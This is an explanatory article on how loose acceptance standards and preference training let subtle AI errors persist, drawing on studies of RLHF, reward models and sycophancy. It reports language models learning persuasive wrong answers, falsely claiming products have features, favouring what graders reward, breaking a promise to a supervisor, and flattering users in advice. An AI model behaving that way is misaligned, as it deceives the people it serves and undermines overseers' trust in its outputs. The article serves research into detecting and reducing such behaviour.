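# Where loose acceptability standards let subtle AI errors and misbehaviour go unnoticed

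## What makes an acceptance standard loose, and which AI work is judged that way?

Some of the work that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce has a right answer or a clear test, as with arithmetic and code. Much of the rest, including advertising copy, personal advice, summaries, and concept art for films and games, has no right answer to check against. People accept such work when it seems good enough, and some AI safety researchers suspect that this lets subtle errors and misbehaviour through. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "good enough" means in each kind of work.

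One small example is an ad from early 2025, when Google released 50 videos, one for each US state, about businesses that use its Gemini model. Fortune (2025) described the video about Wisconsin Cheese Mart, whose owner calls himself "the worst writer ever" on screen. The ad presents a product description for Gouda as Gemini's work. According to Wisconsin's public radio service, WPR, the description credited Gouda with "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". The figure is far off. Experts name cheddar as the most popular cheese, and mozzarella and Parmesan also have significant shares, according to McGraw Hill's *Google Corrects Its AI Super Bowl Ad Before the Game* (2025). Users of the social network X caught the mistake. Google replied that Gemini had not invented the number but had found it online, where it appeared without a source on several websites, including the shop's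 own. According to a company statement in TechRadar's *Google fumbles Gemini Super Bowl ad's cheese statistic*, the owner suggested having Gemini rewrite the text without the statistic.

*Ground truth* is an answer or outcome, independent of the judge's opinion, that can be used to mark work right or wrong. In the Gouda example, the world's actual cheese consumption is ground truth. A *loose acceptance standard* is a test that many different outputs can pass and that rests mainly on the judge's impression or taste. Many descriptions of Gouda would have pleased the shop, and evidently nobody who approved this one checked the number. A *hidden flaw* is a defect that the person accepting the work misses but would object to if someone pointed it out.

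That last condition separates an error from a difference of taste. Once the owner heard about the statistic, he wanted it gone. If a viewer had complained that the description was too chatty, he might have kept it, and the chattiness would not have been an error. The test does not fit every case. A client who learns that a claim is false and keeps it because it sells still has an error in his copy, though no longer a hidden one, and it misleads his customers. A confident critic can also talk a client out of a sound draft, so an objection carries more weight when it rests on something the client can verify.

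The Gouda case is weak evidence about AI because the false figure was already on the web, and a human copywriter with a search engine could have repeated it. It illustrates how a flaw gets past approval but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### The parts of looseness

How loose an acceptance standard is depends on how many different outputs would pass, whether judges agree, whether anyone eventually finds out if the output was right, and who bears the consequences of a mistake. These factors may not go together. The placements below are rough, and a particular job may be judged more loosely or more strictly than its placement suggests.

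| Kind of work | Outputs that pass | Agreement among judges | When the truth arrives | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriting | Many | Good on facts, poorer on appeal | Facts: at once, if someone checks. Sales: later, mixed with other causes | The client, and customers who believe the copy |
| Advice | Several | Varies with the question | Late, often never | Mostly the person who follows it |
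| Summaries | Many wordings, fewer contents | Good on plain misstatements, poorer on emphasis | At once, if someone reads the source | Whoever acts on the summary |
| Concept art | Very many | Poor beyond the brief | Hardly ever | The studio that builds from it |

Of the four, summaries have the strictest standard in principle, because the reader can check them against the source. But checking takes the time that the summary was supposed to save. Advice does have an outcome, but someone who takes a job on a chatbot's recommendation never sees how things would have gone had they turned it down. If a brief for concept art asks for a medieval harbour at dusk, a speedboat at the quay is an error, while almost everything else about the picture is a matter of taste.

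The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) provides a rough measure of how many different outputs would pass. It rated, on a five-point scale, how much each conversation left to Claude's own decision. Calculations, translations and question-and-answer exchanges scored lowest, since the request or the source text largely settles the answer. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. Wide choice alone does not hide errors, however, since users soon notice when an app crashes.

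The same kind of output can also get very different amounts of human involvement. In Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. These figures measure how often people stepped in during the writing. They don't measure how carefully anyone read the result, since a person may spend all 13 rounds on tone.

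### Crisp and fuzzy, easy and hard to supervise

AI safety researchers often describe tasks as crisp or fuzzy, terms that alignment researcher Jan Leike set out in 2024. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, also uses them. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A *fuzzy task*, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Most work falls somewhere between the two, and it can look crisper than it is. The paper lists writing code for an experiment as crisp, but adds that apparently crisp tasks contain many judgement calls about details.

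A task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed, so that mistakes lean in one direction and don't cancel out when more people judge it. This is separate from whether the task is fuzzy. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because it is difficult to specify what makes the answer correct, but almost anyone can supervise it. Estimating from test results whether an AI system will behave well in real use is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues count writing as easy to supervise, though this is open to dispute.

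A loose acceptance standard, by contrast, describes how people approve work, not the work itself. A manager who glances at a spreadsheet, finds it tidy and forwards it has applied a loose standard to arithmetic. The Gouda figure could also have been checked, but people approved the text containing it on general impression. Where a better check exists and nobody uses it, the fairly obvious remedy is to use it, though this is sometimes expensive. Work that is both fuzzy and hard to supervise has no such check.

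### How often human judges agree

Developers of language models have measured how often human judges agree because they train models on those judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the contractors whose rankings trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed about 77% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that researchers comparing two summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

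How often judges agree depends heavily on whether ties count. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked people to compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. Two people agreed in 81% of cases when only votes for a winner counted. With ties included, they agreed in 63% of cases, compared with about a third expected by chance.

So judges of open-ended text agree on most comparisons but split on roughly one in four or five. These studies covered general assistant answers and summaries from older models, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for concept art or advertising. Two competent editors can prefer different drafts, so a split doesn't prove that either has made a mistake. Judges can also agree and be wrong. Several websites gave the same number for Gouda, and none cited a source. If they copied it from one another,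 their mistakes were *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that several judges or models share, and their agreement is weak evidence that the number is correct.

### Turning judgements into training

*Preference training* teaches a model to produce outputs that human or AI judges rate more highly. In the common version, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training on many such choices makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The method suits work without an answer key because the judge only has to choose between two answers. For mathematics or code, developers can instead reward a correct final answer or a passed test.

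People are too slow to rate every output that a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings. It gives each answer a score r. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and learn from the pairs directly.) Whether an answer is true affects this calculation only through the judges' choices.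 A judge who liked the Gouda description and did not know about cheddar would have rewarded the false figure along with the pleasant prose.

An *AI judge* is a language model that grades or compares model outputs. It may give an overall impression or score each criterion in a written list, called a *rubric*. AI judges are cheap, and developers use them in training and testing. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of the comparisons without ties, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other. This agreement shows that GPT-4 imitates human preferences well, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 catches flaws that the humans missed.

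Researchers also use language models to label data, including data on what people ask chatbots to do. For *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) had a model sort Australia-related conversations by subject and compared its labels with human labels on 100 of them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.715, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the broader topic labels, they reused an existing classifier and did not validate it again.

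### How much AI use is of this kind

OpenAI's economists publish data on the topics of ChatGPT messages in a series called Signals. In the global Signals figures that Ma and colleagues use for comparison, practical guidance makes up 28.8% of use and writing 28.1%, or 57% together. Practical guidance covers how-to advice, tutoring, health and self-care, and creative ideas. Writing covers editing, personal messages, fiction, summaries and translation. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that both were still among the leading categories in August 2026, alongside information-seeking. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, had reached 7.8% of messages and was growing fastest.

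The tilt towards writing is stronger at work. In the Signals comparison, writing makes up 39.6% of work-related conversations, guidance 24.6%, and technical help, which includes programming and calculation, 13.8%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also found that writing was the largest work category in all four countries, at 28% to 42%. Writing's lead may be shrinking. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that written and visual materials were still the most common work use on consumer plans in early 2026, but that their share was falling as the share of more specialised tasks grew.

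Anthropic sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations account for 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. Code and technical work make up about a sixth. 80% of the conversations that produce marketing content are for work, while more than 80% of those that produce creative writing or guidance are personal. A client or manager may review marketing copy, but someone who asks for guidance for personal reasons is usually the only one who judges it.

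None of these categories matches a loose acceptance standard exactly. Writing includes translation, where the original text limits much more tightly what is acceptable, and guidance includes tutoring in subjects with definite answers. The counts also leave out much technical work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and Anthropic's shares by output exclude Claude Code. Loosely judged work probably makes up around half of what people ask of consumer chatbots, and a smaller, unknown part of all AI use. Message counts also don't reflect the stakes, so a birthday poem counts as much as a question about chest pain.

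In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that Anthropic began in April 2026, 69% said that AI had improved the quality of their work. The respondents were frequent users judging their own results, so their answers could not take into account any flaws they had missed.

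## How can training on approval favour flaws that reviewers miss?

When judges can't tell a sound draft from a flawed one, they pick more or less at random, so preference training pushes the model towards neither. The flaw can still become more common if flawed drafts are easier to produce, or if judges like something else that comes with it.

The reward model's formula converts how often judges prefer a draft into a difference in score, so an error that fewer judges notice is penalised less. Suppose judges compare an accurate description of a cheese with one that contains a false figure, and the two are otherwise equally appealing. Judges who notice the error choose the accurate draft, and the rest choose at random. If 90% notice, the accurate draft is chosen 95% of the time and scores about 2.9 points higher. If 30% notice, it is chosen 65% of the time and scores about 0.6 points higher.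 If nobody notices, the two drafts score the same.

The accurate draft's lead of 0.6 points can disappear if the false draft is also livelier and liveliness alone is worth one point. If the two effects simply add up, the false draft now leads by 0.4 points and wins about 59% of the time. Training then makes the model more likely to write drafts with this hidden flaw. If 90% of the judges had noticed the error, the false draft would still have trailed despite its livelier prose.

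### Looking good can be cheaper

Readers of a finished text never see the work of checking its figures. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and formatting, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the system never puts more effort into the uncovered qualities than its developer would want, and usually puts in less.

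For example, a system might divide its effort between two equally valuable qualities, only one of which is graded, with returns to each that grow as the square root of effort. If the grade and the developer's real aims each have half the influence on the system's behaviour, it will put 80% of its effort into the graded quality, when the ideal share is 50%.

Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, which is true within the model but doesn't establish how large it is in practice. The model also treats the qualities as separate, so that effort spent on one does nothing for another, but real qualities often go together. A copywriter who reads up on Gouda will probably make fewer mistakes and have better details to offer. Rewarding the details would then also reward some of the checking.

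### Flaws that reviewers miss

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are sound, 100 have a flaw that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 have a flaw that they catch 30% of the time. Reviewers accept all 800 sound drafts, 10 drafts with the easier-to-catch flaw, and 70 with the harder-to-catch one. Of the 880 accepted drafts, 80 are flawed, and 70 of those have the flaw that is harder to catch.

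Review has reduced the share of flawed drafts from 20% to 9%, but the remaining flaws are mostly the kind that reviewers are bad at catching. If the developer trains the next model on the accepted drafts, and that model reproduces their proportions of flaws, the next round of review starts with those proportions. The table shows how they change over ten rounds. Its last column is for a separate example, in which reviewers like the flaw.

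| Rounds of selection | Drafts with a flaw | Share of flawed drafts with the harder flaw | Flattering drafts (separate example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 98% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 99.7% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 2.1% | Nearly all | 20.8% |
| 10 | 0.4% | Nearly all | 38.3% |

Repeated filtering leaves fewer flaws in total, and almost all of those left are the harder kind. The total falls so low only because each round gives reviewers a new 30% chance of catching the harder flaw. If they miss it because none of them knows anything about cheese, looking again doesn't help. Suppose reviewers can always recognise the flaw in 30 of the 100 drafts that have it and never in the other 70. Those 70 then survive every round and eventually make up about 8% of accepted work.

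*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result in a general mathematical form. In the paper's model, people repeatedly choose among outputs according to certain features, and the developer retrains on their choices. If two outputs are identical in those features, people's choices can't change how often one appears relative to the other.

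### Flaws that reviewers like

Training on approval makes flaws that reviewers like, such as flattery, more common, while flaws they miss persist or fade slowly. Suppose 10% of drafts flatter the client, and reviewers accept 95% of those but only 80% of the rest. Each round of training multiplies the odds of a flattering draft by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The share of flattering drafts grows from 10% to about 38% after ten rounds and about 78% after twenty.

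Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the rule behind this. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the merits support.) If a share p of a model's outputs has some trait, training changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / W

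Here W₁ is the average weight that training gives to outputs with the trait, W₀ the average for outputs without it, and W the average for all outputs. If the weights are the acceptance rates, the share of flattering outputs in the flattery example rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.15 / 0.815, or 1.7 percentage points, in the first round. A trait's share doesn't change if the trait has no effect on the weights. It also doesn't change if the model never shows the trait, because p is then zero and training has no examples of it to select.

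Shapira and colleagues also measured how real reward models score sycophancy. They took factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had the model write several replies and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest, where the reward models favoured the correction.

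This kind of selection also happens outside formal training. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that a public dataset, JourneyDB, contains only the enlarged pictures. They prove that retraining on such choices alone raises the average appeal of the outputs towards its maximum while differences in appeal disappear. When people choose from very many candidates, ten rounds of retraining have the same effect as one run of preference training with a tenth of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their experiments with small images, retraining amplified any biases in the rule used to choose the images. The favoured trait can be trivial, such as the habit OpenAI's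 models developed of mentioning goblins.

The worst flaws are those that reviewers don't recognise as flaws but whose effects they enjoy, such as the Gouda figure, which was impressive because it was wrong.

### What the examples assume

Both examples assume that each new model copies the accepted drafts in exact proportion, but real models generalise. A model that has learned to avoid the false figures reviewers caught may become more careful with all figures, which would reduce the hidden errors too. Or it may learn to avoid only the kind that gets caught. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports both results when a lie detector helped to label the training data. A high detection rate produced honest models, while at lower rates one training method could produce deceptive answers more than 85% of the time and another stayed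 below 25%.

The acceptance rates in the examples are also fixed, though people change. Reviewers who have read 500 flattering drafts may tire of them, which would slow the growth. Wei and colleagues instead assume that people's tastes drift towards what the model shows them. Under that assumption, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and preferences settle around it.

The most important assumption is probably that the model trains only on accepted output. If half of the training text in every round instead comes from a fixed collection that is 10% flattering, the flattering share levels off at about 12% and never gets near 38%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data, and Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to a single stable outcome whatever the starting point. Developers also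 use other data, including tasks with known answers, so the ten-round figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any product.

### The 2024 experiment and its problems

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a small language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers knew which outputs were right because readers with no time limit had settled the answers to the questions, and each program had to pass all of its tests, 34 on average.

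The human reviewers didn't have these answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements. They saw outputs for 250 questions per dataset, from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

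| Task | What training rewarded | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | A reward model built on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading questions | A reward model built on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

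Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. The wrong answers had become more persuasive. Before training, a model might argue for one choice and end up defending the other, but after training its arguments were consistent and sometimes cited invented statistics. One faulty program passed all four tests its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Carelessness does not explain the higher approval, since reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

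Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Correctness then improved, and reviewers' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that weak grading, rather than preference training itself, caused the problem.

Later work has weakened this result. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code and reran part of the study for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They found that the training program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't check its answers, so training can improve little except how persuasive the answers sound.

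The three then repeated the training with a newer model that could read full passages, gave those passages to both the model and its grader, and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. With the new model but the shortened text, accuracy hardly rose above chance, which suggests that the missing text mattered a great deal. However, they reran only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings, but nobody has shown how much that contributed.

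According to the ICLR Blogposts analysis, the original team regarded the limited information as part of the design because real reviewers also work with limited information. This is partly fair, since a client approving copy about an unfamiliar product is in much the same position as a grader without the passage. But the model in the study also lacked the passage, whereas a commercial model asked to summarise a report can normally read the report. The study therefore supports a narrower finding, that training on approval produces more convincing errors when neither the model nor the grader has access to the truth. It is poor evidence about how often ordinary preference training has this effect.

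### A shop with known facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helped users choose products in a simulated marketplace. The user could see only the price, while the assistant had a table of features with some entries missing. The researchers compared a small model before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

After training, more than 80% of the model's replies received the top rating, well above the earlier level. When the table didn't say whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, the model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated what the model treated as likely, and found that it had not become much more confused about the facts, but that its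 statements no longer reflected them.

Here users enjoyed the good news and couldn't check it, so they liked the flaw without noticing it. The training was an extreme case because it rewarded users' satisfaction before they could find out what the product was like. On a broader set of 2,400 advice and recommendation scenarios, unsupported claims and other misleading language rose by only about 8–10%.

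### Models that aim at the grader

Training on approval would make flattering drafts more common even if the model had no representation of a reviewer. A model that does have one could also work out what the reviewer will pass. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this *reward-seeking*, where a model adjusts its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

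Models often don't write down such reasoning, so the researchers changed what the model believed and watched what it did. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, graders reward a certain style of writing loops in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the second copy's texts, these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style, so if the first used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. The comparison needs a second authority because a belief about the grader alone might change behaviour just by bringing the style to mind, or by suggesting that users want it too.

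They applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during capability training, before any safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. A similar pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to finish the job. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the later version than in the early one.

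This makes the hidden-flaw argument more worrying, since a reward-seeking model might behave well only where it expects checks. The study doesn't show how often released models do this when they write copy or give advice, because it tested unfinished versions and mostly measured coding style. Reward-seeking also isn't limited to loosely judged work. It increased during training for capability, and the invented documents described graders for tasks with checkable answers.

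### Undetected errors can be counted only where the truth is known

Each of these studies depends on an answer that its reviewers or users lacked. Wen and colleagues chose tasks that a computer could mark, Liang and colleagues built a marketplace and filled in the product tables themselves, and Shapira and colleagues used factual questions. Højmark and colleagues had no independent way to know how reward-seeking o3 was, so they tested their method on models that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards or to side with one authority. One of the reward-hacking models had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

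In ordinary work, nobody has a complete record of which drafts are flawed. The firm with 1,000 drafts would have 120 rejections on record, 90 for the easier flaw and 30 for the harder one, so a manager would conclude that the easier flaw is the main problem. The harder flaw is seven times as common among the accepted drafts, but only someone who already knew which drafts were flawed could work that out. A low complaint rate wouldn't settle the matter either, because the firm would see one whether the work was good or customers missed the same flaws as the reviewers.

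Findings about work with truly loose standards are therefore partly extrapolated from tasks with correct answers, and the extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Reviewers of advertising copy may catch fewer mistakes than the reviewers in Wen's study, since they rarely get paid extra for finding them. But when a task has many acceptable outputs, there are fewer ways to be wrong. Much of a concept painting, for example, makes no factual claim that the artist or model could get wrong. By this argument, training would shift those parts of the painting towards whatever reviewers like, which may or may not be a flaw.

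## Is sycophancy more common in advice, and does it do harm?

If training on approval favours flaws that people like, advice is an obvious place to look for them, since the person who receives it is often its only judge. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations of this kind. The study took a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Roughly a quarter of these concerned health, another quarter careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

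An AI judge then graded the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures imply that about a third of all the sycophantic conversations were about relationships, and that the rate for all other topics combined was about 7%. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user asked it to.

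### What could explain Claude's figures

People pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback adds nine points to the rate of sycophancy and is six points more common in relationship conversations, it explains only about half a point of the roughly 18-point gap in sycophancy between relationships and other domains. It could explain more only if it had a far larger effect in conversations about relationships. The 18% rate for conversations with pushback is also partly a product of the grading, which counts failing to hold a position as sycophancy. Claude can fail in this way only when someone challenges it.

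Anthropic also suggests that one-sided accounts are a cause, and this explanation seems more promising. Claude can check what someone says about a medicine against medical knowledge, but when someone describes a row with a partner, it has only that person's side and no way to check it. Anthropic reports no separate test of this explanation.

The judge was a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, and staff checked only a small subset of its grades by hand. If it classes the same flattery as tact that other Claude models do, it will miss that flattery, and the true rates are higher than reported. It may also have overcounted sycophancy by including ordinary respect for spiritual beliefs, since there is rarely evidence to set against them.

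Anthropic used the findings to train its next models. Its researchers created artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, had Claude answer each one twice, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. They then stress-tested the new model on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, giving it the first part of each conversation as if it had written Claude's side itself. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, so this made it harder for the new model to stop being sycophantic.

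Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and less often on other topics too. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. The comparison may also favour the newer model, because it used conversations in which earlier models had failed.

### Sycophancy where answers can be checked

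Anthropic's study covers only advice, so it can't show whether sycophancy is more common there than elsewhere. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured sycophancy in mathematics in *BrokenMath*. They had a model rewrite problems from 2025 competitions as plausible but false statements, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined. They then asked eleven models to prove the 501 statements. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best but still produced a "proof" 29% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time.

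These rates are far above Claude's 9%, but every question in the mathematics test contained a false claim. Many people who ask for advice say nothing a chatbot should dispute.

Comparisons within the test are more useful. Some problems had a single final answer, and others required a full proof, which is harder to check. When Petrov and colleagues matched the two kinds for difficulty, most models were more sycophantic on the proofs, by up to 22.5 points, but Grok-4 and both DeepSeek models were more sycophantic on the final-answer problems. GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 21% of the proof problems it could solve and 47% of those it couldn't, so some apparent deference may be inability. The researchers counter that a much weaker model, when asked to prove the opposite, true statement, tried to do so 97.7% of the time. That shows that the model attempts whatever the user requests, but not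 that it knew which statement was true.

The best models have since improved a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test built from claims that recent research papers have refuted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August 2026 edition and never claimed to have proved a false statement. In 77 responses it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said that it couldn't find a proof. Other models are less reliable, and no open-weight model scored higher than it would have by always declining to answer. The newer test makes honesty a little easier, though, because it asks models to "try to prove" each claim.

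A single test that covers both personal and technical subjects gives a fairer comparison. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had one language model play a user who sends five messages and presses for a conclusion that the facts don't support. Its 390 sycophancy scenarios cover six areas of life, with nearly the same mix of situations and stakes in each. Averaged over eight models from 2026, the failure rate was 57% for family and friends and 30% for science and technology. The simulated users were about equally persistent in every area, so differences in pushback are unlikely to explain the gap. Emotional closeness can't fully explain it either, because the rate for work and careers was 56%.

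The absolute rates are less informative than the difference between them, because the scenarios are artificial and the researchers selected them partly for difficulty. A single overgenerous sentence in a draft email can count as a failure, and only about a third of failures were severe. The "science and technology" category is also only a rough proxy for work that has known correct answers.

GPT-6 Astra took both this test and the one with refuted mathematical claims. It failed 27% of the everyday scenarios but made no false claims of proof. The everyday test applies more pressure and has a stricter standard, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Astra's failure rate on the everyday test fell to 3% when it was instructed to put accuracy first, so much of the gap can be closed without retraining.

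Sycophancy also varies between subjects that have established answers. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, found rates from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry. The study's AI judges disagreed most over replies that combined sympathy, hedging and correction, a mix common in personal advice. Some of the measured difference between advice and technical work may therefore come from how the judges scored replies.

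### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often chatbots side with their users and what happens when they do. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

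The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot set to either endorse or criticise their behaviour. All ratings used a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
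|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

In messages to the other person, 50% of people who had received the endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Neither warmer wording nor the label made a significant difference to how people judged the conflict.

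Whether this counts as harm depends on who was right. In the imagined conflicts, forum users had already judged the participant to be in the wrong, so by that standard the endorsement led people further into error. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that criticised them may have persuaded them to apologise needlessly.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results can't show how much of the difference came from praise raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. The researchers recorded what people intended to do, but not whether any relationship suffered.

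*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer experiment that did include a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. On average, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group, which is a small effect. Sycophancy seemed to have this effect mainly by making people feel understood, and the researchers found no sign that greater certainty was responsible.

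### Whether people notice, and whether they mind

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again. They didn't seem to think these replies were biased. In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants described the sycophantic AI as objective, or something similar, in 7% of their written comments on it, compared with 8% for the other version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

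*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, suggests that without a reference answer, users have little to help them tell real insight from repetition of their own views. Yet people also miss sycophancy in technical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and half noticed no difference. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly, the participant kept believing the theory and rated that chatbot as unreliable.

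It may be easier to notice flattery aimed at someone else. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read other people's conversations with chatbots, including some chatbots instructed to flatter. Readers rated the chatbots instructed to flatter as clearly more sycophantic. They disliked obvious attempts to please, liked enthusiasm, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. A chatbot that agrees too readily without obviously trying to please may therefore cause little annoyance.

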